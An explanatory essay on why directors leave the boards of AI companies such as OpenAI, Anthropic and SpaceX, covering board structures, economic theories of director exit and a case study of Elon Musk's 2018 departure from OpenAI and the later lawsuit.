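# Why directors leave the boards of AI companies, and how to read what they say

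## How AI company boards are built and how a seat falls vacant

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners, and it hires and fires the chief executive. In recent years directors, founders and trustees have left the governing bodies of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. Usually the person leaving, or the company, gave a reason in a sentence or two, and nobody outside could check it.

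Outsiders tend to explain a director's departure as either consolidation of control or distance from risk. In the first case, some person or group has gained the power to decide who sits on the board or how it votes, and the director has lost out. In the second, the director wants a smaller legal, reputational or moral share in what the company may do. Many directors leave for more ordinary reasons, such as a new job. To tell these causes apart, it helps to know first who could have removed the director and who picks the replacement, both of which differ a good deal from company to company.

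### What directors do and what they owe

Anthropic introduced its own unusual structure by first describing the usual one, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them if they fail in their duties. Customers, employees and the general public have none of these rights. Many directors also take part of their pay in shares, so they gain when stockholders do.

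Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages what belongs to others. The duty of care requires them to read the board papers, ask questions and be properly informed before they vote. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of any private interest and stay out of decisions where the two conflict. It also requires them to keep the board's business confidential, which is one reason departing directors say so little.

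Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance those interests with the interests of people the company's conduct affects and the development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI agreed to a stricter rule in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which directors of its commercial arm may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A director there who believed that colleagues were trading safety for revenue could therefore object on legal as well as moral grounds.

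A person can attend a company's board meetings, or hold power over its board, without being one of its directors. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, has held three such posts. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board. As a trustee he had a say in who became a director but no part in running the company. In September 2026 he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. He votes on the Foundation's board and owes the Foundation duties of care and loyalty. The Foundation announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the business's own board, a role that lets him follow the discussion but does not generally carry a director's legal duties.

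The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained; it can only elect and remove directors, who could then do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described trustees with one-year terms and a broad right to ask the company for information, which the company may refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential data. Trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. A trustee's exit therefore does not change the board, at least until the trust next fills or clears a seat. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*),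 no board seat changed hands as a result.

Executives who sit on the board hold two posts and can lose one while keeping the other. They also depend on the people they are supposed to oversee. Gwynne Shotwell is SpaceX's president, chief operating officer and a director. Elon Musk, the chief executive, has historically set her base salary, and his votes decide whether she keeps her board seat. Companies appoint independent directors to offset this dependence. OpenAI has promised that a majority of its commercial arm's directors will be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who meets that test.

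### Who appoints and removes directors at three companies

OpenAI has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates this arrangement to 28 October 2025. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, signed the day before, the Foundation's board has sole authority to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares called Class N. Only the Foundation's board can give up those shares. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitments before she agreed not to object, as Delaware News (2025) reported. Both texts apply the word "sole" to appointing directors but not to removing them, so they do not fully settle whether anyone else could remove a director, though only the Foundation's board could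 appoint the successor.

The Foundation is a nonprofit with no stockholders, and the board of such a body ordinarily picks its own members. Many of the same people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's, as Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, and Bret Taylor chairs both. So when the Foundation's directors judge the company's directors, they are to a large extent judging themselves. The memorandum contains some partial remedies. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may not be a director of the company, but may observe all its board meetings; people on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each; and within a year of the restructuring, at least one more of the Foundation's existing directors had to be serving on the Foundation's board alone. A director might leave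 the company's board solely to meet that last commitment.

Anthropic divides the power to choose directors between the trust and the company's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of selling shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board, with four of its seven seats. The co-founders hold a single Class F share through their own company, Founder LLC. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on anything put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a founder's departure also changes the number of votes there.

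Before the offering, the seats were filled slightly differently. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed two directors elected by common stockholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president), one elected by investors with preferred shares (Yasmin Razavi), and four seats for the trust. The investors' seat now falls under the founders' vote along with the Amodeis' own, so Razavi could keep her seat but answer to different people.

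How secure the trust's control is remains somewhat disputed. From the start, the trust's lawyers described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a director elected by the trust has a secure seat only as long as the founders and employees tolerate the trust.

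SpaceX's rule is much simpler, because in practice Musk decides. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June for its share offering, sets out two classes of stock. Class A shares, which are offered to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders, voting separately, elect a majority of the board, and Musk controls that vote while he holds most of the Class B voting power. He also controls the election of the remaining directors while he holds a majority of the combined vote. Before the offering he had 93.6% of the Class B shares and 85.1% of the combined vote, according to figures investingLive (2026) took from the filing, and he could remove Class B directors and fill vacancies among them. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained in a letter to SpaceX that Class B holders would control 51% of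 the seats for as long as a single Class B share existed.

Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, which means that he would have to vote against himself. Most controlling shareholders don't go this far. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and that controllers rely on their power to replace the board.

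### Six ways to leave

Suppose a fictional company, Tallis AI, posts one sentence on its website: "Ines Holm has left the board." That sentence is consistent with at least six different accounts of what happened.

- Holm resigned freely. She had accepted a university post, nobody had asked her to go, and her colleagues tried to talk her out of it.
- Holm resigned under pressure. The investor with most of the votes rang her and told her that he would vote her out on Monday. Her letter of resignation has the same wording as it would have had if she had left for the university.
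- The stockholders removed her by vote. She had refused to resign, and the people with the power to remove her used it.
- She negotiated her exit. Lawyers for Holm and for Tallis spent three weeks on the terms: she gives up the seat, the company pays her legal costs, each side promises not to criticise the other, and both approve the Friday announcement.
- Her term ended and nobody renewed it. The committee that proposes candidates left her name off the list for the annual meeting. There was no vote against her, because there was no vote on her at all.
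- The company abolished her seat. Tallis cut its board from seven members to five, and hers was one of the two places that went.

The announcement is true in every case, but it omits who made the decision, which is what a reader would most like to know.

These categories also overlap in practice. A director may be tired of the job and hear in the same week that the controlling shareholder wants her gone. Where one person can remove any director, formal removals will probably be rare, because a phone call asking the director to resign has the same effect and leaves less of a record. An absence of removal votes at SpaceX would therefore be weak evidence that directors leave by choice. A director elected by Anthropic's trust has more to fear from a call by the trustees than from one by the chief executive, who cannot remove her.

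Terms of office matter for the same reason. Most large American companies now elect every director every year, so anyone who wants a director gone can wait for the next annual meeting. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to split its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share no longer exists. Waiting for a term to end would then take up to three years, and pressure or a negotiated exit would be quicker. The trustees serve one-year terms, so the wait for them is at most a year.

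Boards also change size. Anthropic's board had five directors when the company set up the trust in 2023, and the plan was for the trust to elect one of them, then two, then three. By 2026 the board had seven seats.

An empty seat can shift power on a board. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats at Anthropic, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. Under the company's charter at that date, the chief executive broke any tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If a vote had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided it, whereas the trust's directors would have had a majority if Kreps's seat had been filled. There is no sign that anyone wanted this result, and no published sign that such a vote took place, but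 it is a reason to ask how long a vacancy lasts as well as why it arose.

### What outsiders cannot see

Companies do not normally publish board minutes, how each director voted, or the emails and calls in which people settled the terms of an exit. Such records mostly come out only when somebody sues. A publicly traded company must report a director's departure within days, but a private company has no such duty. Discussing how to judge a company's governance, Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "they're not required to make very much public."

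Sometimes even the rules are not public. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, the agreement that governs the trust was private, and so was a separate voting agreement that might have restricted the trust's choice of directors. When Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining its board, it said the trust had appointed him. It did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, another director, when it announced his appointment, so loops had to work this out by elimination. In the same post, loops wrote that Kreps "presumably" left because of a conflict of interest.

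Regulators see more than the public does, but they may not be told when a director leaves. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The list of events that require such notice does not include a director's departure. OpenAI also promised a public report on its mission at least once a year, and in September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for the first.

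An outsider who wants to know why Ines Holm left Tallis has the date, the rules on who could have removed her (if the company has published them), and whatever she and the company choose to say. The rules can exclude some of the six histories, but they can't show whether she chose to resign or was forced to. Her own words may be the only first-hand evidence of that. She must still keep what happened in the company's meetings confidential, and if she negotiated her exit, its lawyers may have approved her press statement.

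## What governance theory says about leaving or staying

A director like Ines Holm can rarely explain herself in full, so outsiders tend to fall back on general ideas about why people in her position leave. Economists and management scholars have supplied four. These start from different assumptions about what a director wants, so they predict that different people will leave at different times. Two of them were meant to explain how boards work rather than why directors resign, so their implications for exits are partly inferred.

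### Speaking up or walking out

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what customers or members do when a firm, party or state gets worse. Some leave, which he called exit. Others stay and press for change, which he called voice. He was mostly interested in how one affects the other, and argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice.

Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly for years although lorries competed with it for freight. He thought the competition had made improvement less likely, because the shippers who minded most about delays switched to lorries instead of pressing the railway's managers to do better. The managers hardly missed the income, since the state covered their losses. A board can lose its critics in much the same way. If the directors who worry most about a company's conduct can easily find something better to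 do, they will probably leave first, and the remaining directors will raise fewer objections.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. But he also thought that voice works better with a threat of exit behind it. He saw what happens without that threat in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and found their predictable objections easy to discount.

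Hirschman also argued that members of an organisation whose output reaches everyone can't fully leave it, which applies unusually well to AI companies. A parent who moves a child from a poor state school to a private one, for example, still has to live among people whom the state school educated. Members of such an organisation may stay because they fear that it will get worse without them, and Hirschman warned that they can talk themselves into staying far too long. He thought that if they do leave, it makes sense to do so in protest and keep arguing from outside.

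Applied to a board, this suggests that the director who leaves will often be the most committed critic, will leave after objecting without success, and will want to say why.

### Putting the choice into numbers

On Hirschman's account, the decision to leave depends largely on whether speaking up stands a chance. A simple rule makes this explicit. A director stays if

pB − C > E

where p is the chance that her staying changes the outcome, B is the value she puts on that change, C is what staying costs her, and E is her net gain from leaving.

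Suppose Holm wants Tallis AI to delay a product until its engineers have finished testing it. She values the delay at B = 100, in arbitrary units. She puts the drawbacks of staying, which are time, quarrels and risk to her reputation, at C = 8, and the benefit of leaving at E = 2, perhaps because a university has offered her a pleasant post. If p is the probability that staying secures the delay, she stays when 100p − 8 is greater than 2, which requires p to exceed 0.10. The threshold is (C + E) / B, so it falls when she cares more about the outcome and rises when the job gets more unpleasant.

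Suppose Holm has an ally on the board, Amir Solberg, who also wants the delay. With his support p is 0.15, so staying is worth 15 − 8 = 7 to her, well over 2. Then Solberg takes a job abroad and p drops to 0.05. Staying is now worth 5 − 8 = −3, and Holm resigns too. One resignation can therefore lead to another without any coordination. An outsider who sees two resignations in a month will suspect a joint protest or a purge, although Solberg left for reasons unrelated to Tallis.

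The chain can also stop with Solberg. Holm may decide that, with him gone, only she can prevent a serious accident at Tallis, and so value what she might achieve more highly. At p = 0.05 she stays if B is above 200. She is then Hirschman's member who dares not leave. This makes the rule rather dangerous for anyone who believes that the stakes are enormous, because almost anyone can believe they have a very small chance of making a difference. If B is 10,000, a one-in-five-hundred chance is enough to keep her on the board.

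That conclusion depends on E staying at 2, which it probably wouldn't for a director who cares about the outcome, because leaving might also change what Tallis does, for instance by alarming its investors or a regulator. If the chance of that is q, leaving is worth qB + E, and Holm stays only if (p − q)B is greater than C + E. With the original numbers, p would have to exceed q by more than 0.10, so a director with p = 0.15 and q = 0.08 would leave. With B at 10,000, the gap need only exceed 0.001. When the stakes are very high, the director's own comfort hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether she is more likely to change what Tallis does by staying or by leaving.

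Directors probably don't do this calculation, but there is some evidence that they respond to the factors in it. *Time for Me to Fly* (Boivie, Graffin and Pollock, 2012) found that directors of large firms were less likely to leave when they could influence the company, when the seat brought prestige, and when being a director was part of how they saw themselves. They were more likely to leave if they sat on other boards or ran another company. In terms of the rule, influence raises p and other commitments raise C. The researchers inferred motives from who left and did not measure them directly.

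Boivie, Graffin and Pollock also argued that most exits are voluntary or by mutual consent. Most earlier studies had looked at companies in trouble, such as those that went bankrupt or had to correct their accounts, and had assumed that the directors who left had little choice. If most exits are in fact voluntary or mutual, an outsider who knows nothing else about a resignation should first suspect that the director was too busy.

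### Guarding a reputation

Hirschman's director wants to change the company, whereas *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes an outside director (one who isn't also a manager) as wanting above all to keep a good professional reputation.

Fama and Jensen divide business decisions into four steps. Someone has to propose a decision, approve it, carry it out, and check the results. Managers propose decisions and carry them out. If they don't bear most of the financial consequences, they may serve themselves at the owners' expense, so other people need to do the approving and checking. At the top of an organisation, the board does this. Fama and Jensen thought that organisations without this division would tend to lose out to those that had it.

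Managers often nominate outside directors, so it isn't obvious why those directors would do this job well. Fama and Jensen argued that they have reputations to protect. Most hold senior posts elsewhere, and their value to employers depends mainly on those posts. A board seat lets them show that they are also good at overseeing decisions. Their board pay is small by comparison, but their reputations suffer badly if the company's internal checks fail and an outside bidder has to take it over to fix the problems.

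In theory, a director who sees trouble coming has a reason to leave before it becomes public, and to do so quietly, since a dramatic resignation would tie her name to it. Studies have found that companies tend to do worse after surprise resignations, which is at least consistent with this. But concern for her reputation can also keep her on the board. A director who wants to be known for good oversight may gain more by staying to fix the problem, and may look bad if she deserts her colleagues during a crisis.

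There is reasonable evidence that other people hold a company's troubles against its directors. In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2021) studied outside directors linked to the forced dismissal of a chief executive. Shareholders withheld noticeably more votes from these directors at later re-elections. The effect lasted, and it was larger for directors who had been favourable to the chief executive or were responsible for monitoring him through their committee work. A director who expects a messy dismissal therefore has something to lose by still being on the board when it happens.

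How much this fear drives exits is less clear. Boivie, Graffin and colleagues (2016) noted that researchers have usually assumed the reputational motive and seldom studied it directly. *Time for Me to Fly* found that damaging events weakened the pull of a prestigious company on its directors, as Fama and Jensen's reasoning would suggest, but made directors of companies with little prestige less likely to leave. *Stay or Leave*, a theoretical paper on resignations in a crisis, offers a way to explain such mixed results. A director's sense of herself as an individual, her ties to particular colleagues and her sense of belonging to the group can conflict in a crisis.

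### Bargaining with a successful chief executive

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explained why a board might restrain a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their account, the chief executive and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who should fill each vacant seat. He would like someone friendly, while they may prefer someone independent. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with his possible replacements. In a working-paper version, *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors*, they tied that power to an estimate of his ability that changes with his past performance.

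Suppose the directors of Tallis think their chief executive is worth 10 to the company and the best available successor would be worth 7. The company would be 3 worse off without him, so they will accept a somewhat friendlier board to keep him, as long as they think it does less than 3 worth of damage. After two very good years they may rate him at 15, and the limit rises to 8. After two bad years they rate him at 6, less than his successor, and he has no leverage to ask for anything. A chief executive's success thus tends to weaken the board that is supposed to check him, even when every director acts sensibly.

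In a later survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) concluded that boards do appear to evolve with the chief executive's bargaining power. Company performance, a change of chief executive and a change of ownership also seemed to affect how boards change. They reported that a board's make-up had no clear relation to company performance, but was associated with different decisions about replacing the chief executive. So an outsider can't expect to spot a weakened board from the company's results.

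The bargain is over who joins the board, so a departure matters mainly because it creates a vacancy. An independent director might truthfully say she is retiring for health reasons, and her replacement might still make the board friendlier to the chief executive. The choice of successor is therefore better evidence of a shift in power than her reason for leaving. One rough measure of that shift is the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office.

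Under the decision rule, the bargain can also cause exits. Each friendly newcomer reduces the remaining independent directors' chance of winning an argument. Once p falls below a director's threshold, she leaves, which opens another seat to bargain over.

### When colleagues pass a director over

In all three accounts so far, the director calculates what she can achieve or stands to lose. Some research suggests she might leave for a more personal reason, because she thinks her colleagues undervalue her.

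In *Undervaluation of directors in the board hierarchy*, Garg, Li and Shaw (2018) studied companies that had recently gone public. The boards of such companies usually have to set up a formal structure, with a board chair and committee chairs. The researchers compared each director's qualifications, by the usual criteria for board leadership, with the posts the director received. They called a well-qualified director without a matching post undervalued. The more undervaluation there was on a board, the more often its undervalued directors left, especially if the board met frequently. The researchers thought that boards with more undervaluation were likely to develop a bad atmosphere. Chief executives were also more likely to leave these boards.

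Garg, Li and Shaw again found a link between undervaluation and departures in *Entrepreneurial firms grow up* (2019). In *Director Exit*, a related conference paper, Garg and Li compared each outside director's prestige with her power on the board, relative to the other outside directors, and found that the gap between the two predicted exits.

These are correlations, and a board may have passed over a director for an important committee because she had already hinted that she wouldn't stay long. Even so, being passed over fits the decision rule quite well. A director without a committee has less influence, which lowers p, and she has to sit through meetings with people who preferred somebody else, which raises C.

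Directors may also leave because they disagree politically with the chief executive. MacLellan (2023), in *Board members who don't share a CEO's political views are likely to leave*, described a study led by John Busenbark of the University of Notre Dame that looked at large American companies. Directors were more likely to quit when they did not share a new chief executive's ideology than when they did. This suggests that money, time and reputation are not the only reasons directors leave. It also suggests looking at the months after a new chief executive arrives, whereas in Hermalin and Weisbach's account a chief executive has the most bargaining power over the board when established and successful.

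### How well the theories fit AI companies

Most of this research concerns ordinary companies with ordinary shareholders. AI companies differ in several ways, and some of the research's assumptions apply to them much better than others.

The weakest assumption is that a board can dismiss the chief executive. Fama and Jensen wrote that boards always have this power, and OpenAI's board legally had it when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within a week. The board could not remove him and keep the company intact. To estimate p, a director therefore needs to consider what the engineers and investors would do the next day, as well as how the board would vote.

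This makes Hermalin and Weisbach's idea of bargaining power rather stronger. In the Tallis example, a successor is worth 7 only if the staff will work for her. If enough of them would leave with the old chief executive, she might be worth only 2, and his departure would mean a loss of 8 instead of 3, although he is no more able than before. A chief executive whose staff are loyal and can easily find work elsewhere can ask a great deal of his board.

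The chief executive may have little direct say over vacancies at Anthropic or OpenAI, though, because the trust and the Foundation fill most or all of the seats. Any bargaining has to happen one level up, for example when Anthropic's trustees consult the chief executive about who will succeed them, so a study of his influence should cover the trust as well as the board. At SpaceX there is little bargaining to study, because Musk's votes decide who fills the seats, and an independent director's p is roughly the chance that she can persuade him.

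SpaceX also departs from Fama and Jensen's expectation that where a few people both make and approve the decisions, those people would own most of the company, because outsiders would be wary of buying in without protection. SpaceX has offered shares to the public while Musk keeps control. Hostile takeovers are also little threat at these companies, because a bidder would have to win over Musk at SpaceX, the Foundation's board at OpenAI, and both the founders and the trust at Anthropic. Directors there can still ruin their reputations, but the damage would have to come from a scandal, a lawsuit or an accident.

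Fama and Jensen also considered nonprofits, which nobody can take over. They observed that nonprofit boards often choose their own members, include few voting insiders, and consist mainly of unpaid people who donate substantial sums. These gifts reassure other donors that the directors take the job seriously. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation don't qualify for its board by making large personal donations, and the board's overlap with that of the business gives outsiders even less of this reassurance.

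Directors who are there for the mission may hold no shares in the company. The theories still largely apply to them, because Fama and Jensen relied on reputation, and Hirschman's members needed only to care about the organisation. But having no shares removes one reason for keeping quiet. Huang, Segal and colleagues, in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, listed three motives directors have for hiding why they left: protecting existing shareholdings, preserving business relationships and hoping for future board seats. A director without shares still has the other two, as well as her duty of confidentiality.

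Of the four accounts, Hirschman's seems to need the least adjustment for AI companies. A director who resigns because she fears what her company's AI might do will still live in the world it affects, so leaving solves little. The stakes are also unusually large, so she can easily justify staying for a slim chance of making a difference, but she risks becoming the colleague whose objections everyone can predict. Hirschman recommended protesting from outside instead, but confidentiality often prevents her from saying more than that she disagreed. This is probably why some directors who would be good candidates for resigning in protest either stay or leave silently.

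The research on undervalued directors is harder to judge because it covers the years just after a company goes public, a period that is only beginning for SpaceX and Anthropic. The measure may also be misleading at companies with unusual rules. For instance, a safety expert who sits on both of OpenAI's boards cannot chair the Foundation's safety committee, however much her colleagues value her.

Time pressure works the same way at AI companies as anywhere else. Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis while serving on Anthropic's board, so he belongs to the group that Boivie and colleagues found more likely to leave. If he left, an outsider would need good evidence before preferring a more dramatic explanation than time pressure.

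The table below shows what to expect under each account. The last column is the least certain, because directors with different motives can give the same excuse. In a study by Dewally and Peck, half of the directors who publicly announced their resignations said they were busy.

| Account | Who leaves | When | What they are likely to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirschman | The most committed critic, unless loyalty or fear of what would follow keeps her | After she has objected and given up hope of being heard, or after an ally has gone | That she disagreed, as far as confidentiality allows |
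| Fama and Jensen | An outside director whose career depends on a name for good judgment | Before a failure becomes public | Very little, or that she has other commitments |
| Hermalin and Weisbach | An independent director, with someone closer to the chief executive taking the seat | After the chief executive has had a run of success | Something polite about the right time to move on |
| Garg and colleagues | A well-qualified director without a chair's post | In the first years after the company goes public, especially if the board meets often | That she has other interests, and rarely that she felt slighted |
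| Boivie and colleagues | A director with other board seats or a company to run | At any time | That she is too busy, which may well be true |

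## Leaving because control has shifted to someone else

A director who leaves because control has shifted has either lost a contest for it or is an obstacle to whoever won. Outsiders can check this explanation more easily than most, because control depends in large part on written rules.

### Comparing control before and after

An outsider can test whether control shifted by listing who could appoint directors, who could remove them and who could outvote whom on the day before the exit. They can then make the same list for a date some months later, when the company has filled or abolished the seat, to see what changed and work out who gained from it.

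Suppose Tallis AI has five directors. Its founder and chief executive elects two, and its main investor elects three, including Ines Holm. The investor's directors can therefore outvote the chief executive's and dismiss him. In March the investor sells half its shares to the chief executive, along with the right to elect one of its three directors. Once he fills that seat, his directors can outvote the investor's. Holm resigns in June, but the shift in control doesn't yet explain why.

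She may have opposed the sale, lost, and left because she saw no point in staying to lose every later vote. In that case, control shifted before she left. Or the chief executive may have eased her out because he couldn't use his new right until she gave up the third seat, and her exit would have completed the shift. A successor who was ready on the day she resigned, or a term about her seat in the sale contract, would suggest that he eased her out.

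A director's exit can also shift control by accident. When Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board, his empty seat could have given the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. At OpenAI in 2023, three directors left for separate reasons, which reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes became enough to dismiss Sam Altman.

The test won't show a shift in control where one person already has full control. Elon Musk can choose and remove SpaceX's directors, and an independent director's resignation wouldn't change that. She might leave because she had no influence, but her exit wouldn't show that anyone had gained power.

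### Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018

Musk's exit from OpenAI's board is the best documented case, because the two sides later went to court and many of their private messages became public. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). On 20 February 2018 OpenAI announced that he would leave the board but continue donating and advising. It explained that Tesla, the carmaker he runs, was becoming more focused on AI, so his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict".

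OpenAI did not mention that its founders had spent months arguing about who would control it. It published some of their emails in March 2024 and more that December. By the summer of 2017, Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. On 13 September Musk proposed that the first investors, of whom he would be by far the largest, appoint four directors and that holders of common stock elect three. He expected those three to be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or more.

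A week later Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He objected that the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He was also uneasy about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that they could either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

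A few months later, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI in June 2017 to lead Tesla's AI work, suggested in an email that OpenAI could attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders on 1 February 2018 and agreed with it, writing that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivalling Google. They rejected the idea, and Musk left the board before the end of the month.

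By the before-and-after test, Musk lost little legal power. He had held one vote on a nonprofit board that chose its own members. Four directors remained after he left: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a foundation that had given OpenAI money. Three of them had negotiated against Musk in the talks. His real power came from his donations, and he had already used it by withholding them. He left because he had failed to gain control, which is slightly different from losing it. The other founders gained power, especially Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm without Musk.

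#### What each side said later

In February 2019 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had needed to concentrate on engineering and manufacturing problems at Tesla and SpaceX. He added that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for some of the same people, and that he hadn't agreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do. Within a year he had publicly added a disagreement to the conflict of interest as a reason for leaving, but he didn't say what the disagreement was about.

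OpenAI gave a much blunter account in 2024. It said that Musk had wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board at the start and be chief executive, and that the others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. According to OpenAI, he left saying that its chance of success was zero and that he would build a competitor inside Tesla.

By then Musk was suing, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and asking the court to remove them both. Altman in turn accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Each side therefore had a strong interest in how people understood Musk's exit. OpenAI's case looked better if he had wanted a for-profit company himself and resented not running it, while his own did if he had trusted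 the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

The emails give both of them some support. Musk negotiated for a for-profit company that he would control at first, but when the talks failed, he told the others to commit to the nonprofit or leave. Brockman's private diary, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the case, is awkward for OpenAI. In late 2017 he worried that it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and that Musk could fairly say they had not been honest with him. Brockman was apparently still considering a for-profit company without Musk while Musk was asking for a commitment to the nonprofit.

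#### What the trial decided

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, ruling that the claims of "breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment are dismissed as untimely" (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, citing CNBC).

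The time limits were three years for the claim about the charity and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk filed in 2024, so the argument was largely about what he knew, or should have known, by 2021 or 2022, depending on the claim. He told the court that he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that someone so closely involved with the company in its early years should have known much sooner. The jury deliberated for less than two hours before agreeing with OpenAI.

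The verdict therefore concerned what Musk should have known, not why he left. It also did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, as he pointed out the same day when he said he would appeal. The testimony gave little reason to trust either side's account. Witnesses called Altman dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Musk as a competitor with a grudge. The emails of 2017 and 2018 are better evidence about Musk's exit than anything either man said in 2026, because the two men wrote them before anyone had sued.

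#### How true the stated reason was

Musk's conflict of interest over Tesla was real. Tesla had hired one of OpenAI's leading researchers eight months earlier, and Musk wanted to pursue advanced AI there. A director can't easily hear both companies' plans when he runs one that competes with the other for the same few experts, and a lawyer would probably have advised Musk to leave one board or the other.

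But the conflict can't be the whole reason, because Musk had been willing to accept it. In September 2017 he proposed to control OpenAI while running Tesla, which would have made the conflict worse. He could argue that the later plan to merge the two would have ended it. In both cases he wanted to stay if he was in charge, and he left when the others refused.

The conflict was also partly a result of the dispute. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk meant to build a competitor inside Tesla because he could not run OpenAI and did not believe it would succeed without him. In that case, he was about to create the "potential future conflict" himself. The statement was accurate, but it left out the dispute that had helped cause the conflict.

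Both sides had reasons not to say more. OpenAI needed money and was introducing new donors in the same announcement, so a public quarrel with its most famous backer would not have helped. Musk could leave without admitting that his co-founders had turned him down. An outsider in 2018 could have noticed that Musk had worked on AI at Tesla for years while sitting on OpenAI's board, and wondered why the conflict mattered only then. The answer came out six years later, after a lawsuit.

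### Founders who leave their own companies

Musk wanted to provide most of the money and keep control. Most founders have to choose between wealth and control. Noam Wasserman, who studied founders at Harvard Business School, called this a choice between being rich and being king in his 2008 article *The Founder's Dilemma*. A founder who wants the company to grow needs cash, experienced managers and often co-founders, and has to give up shares and board seats to get them.

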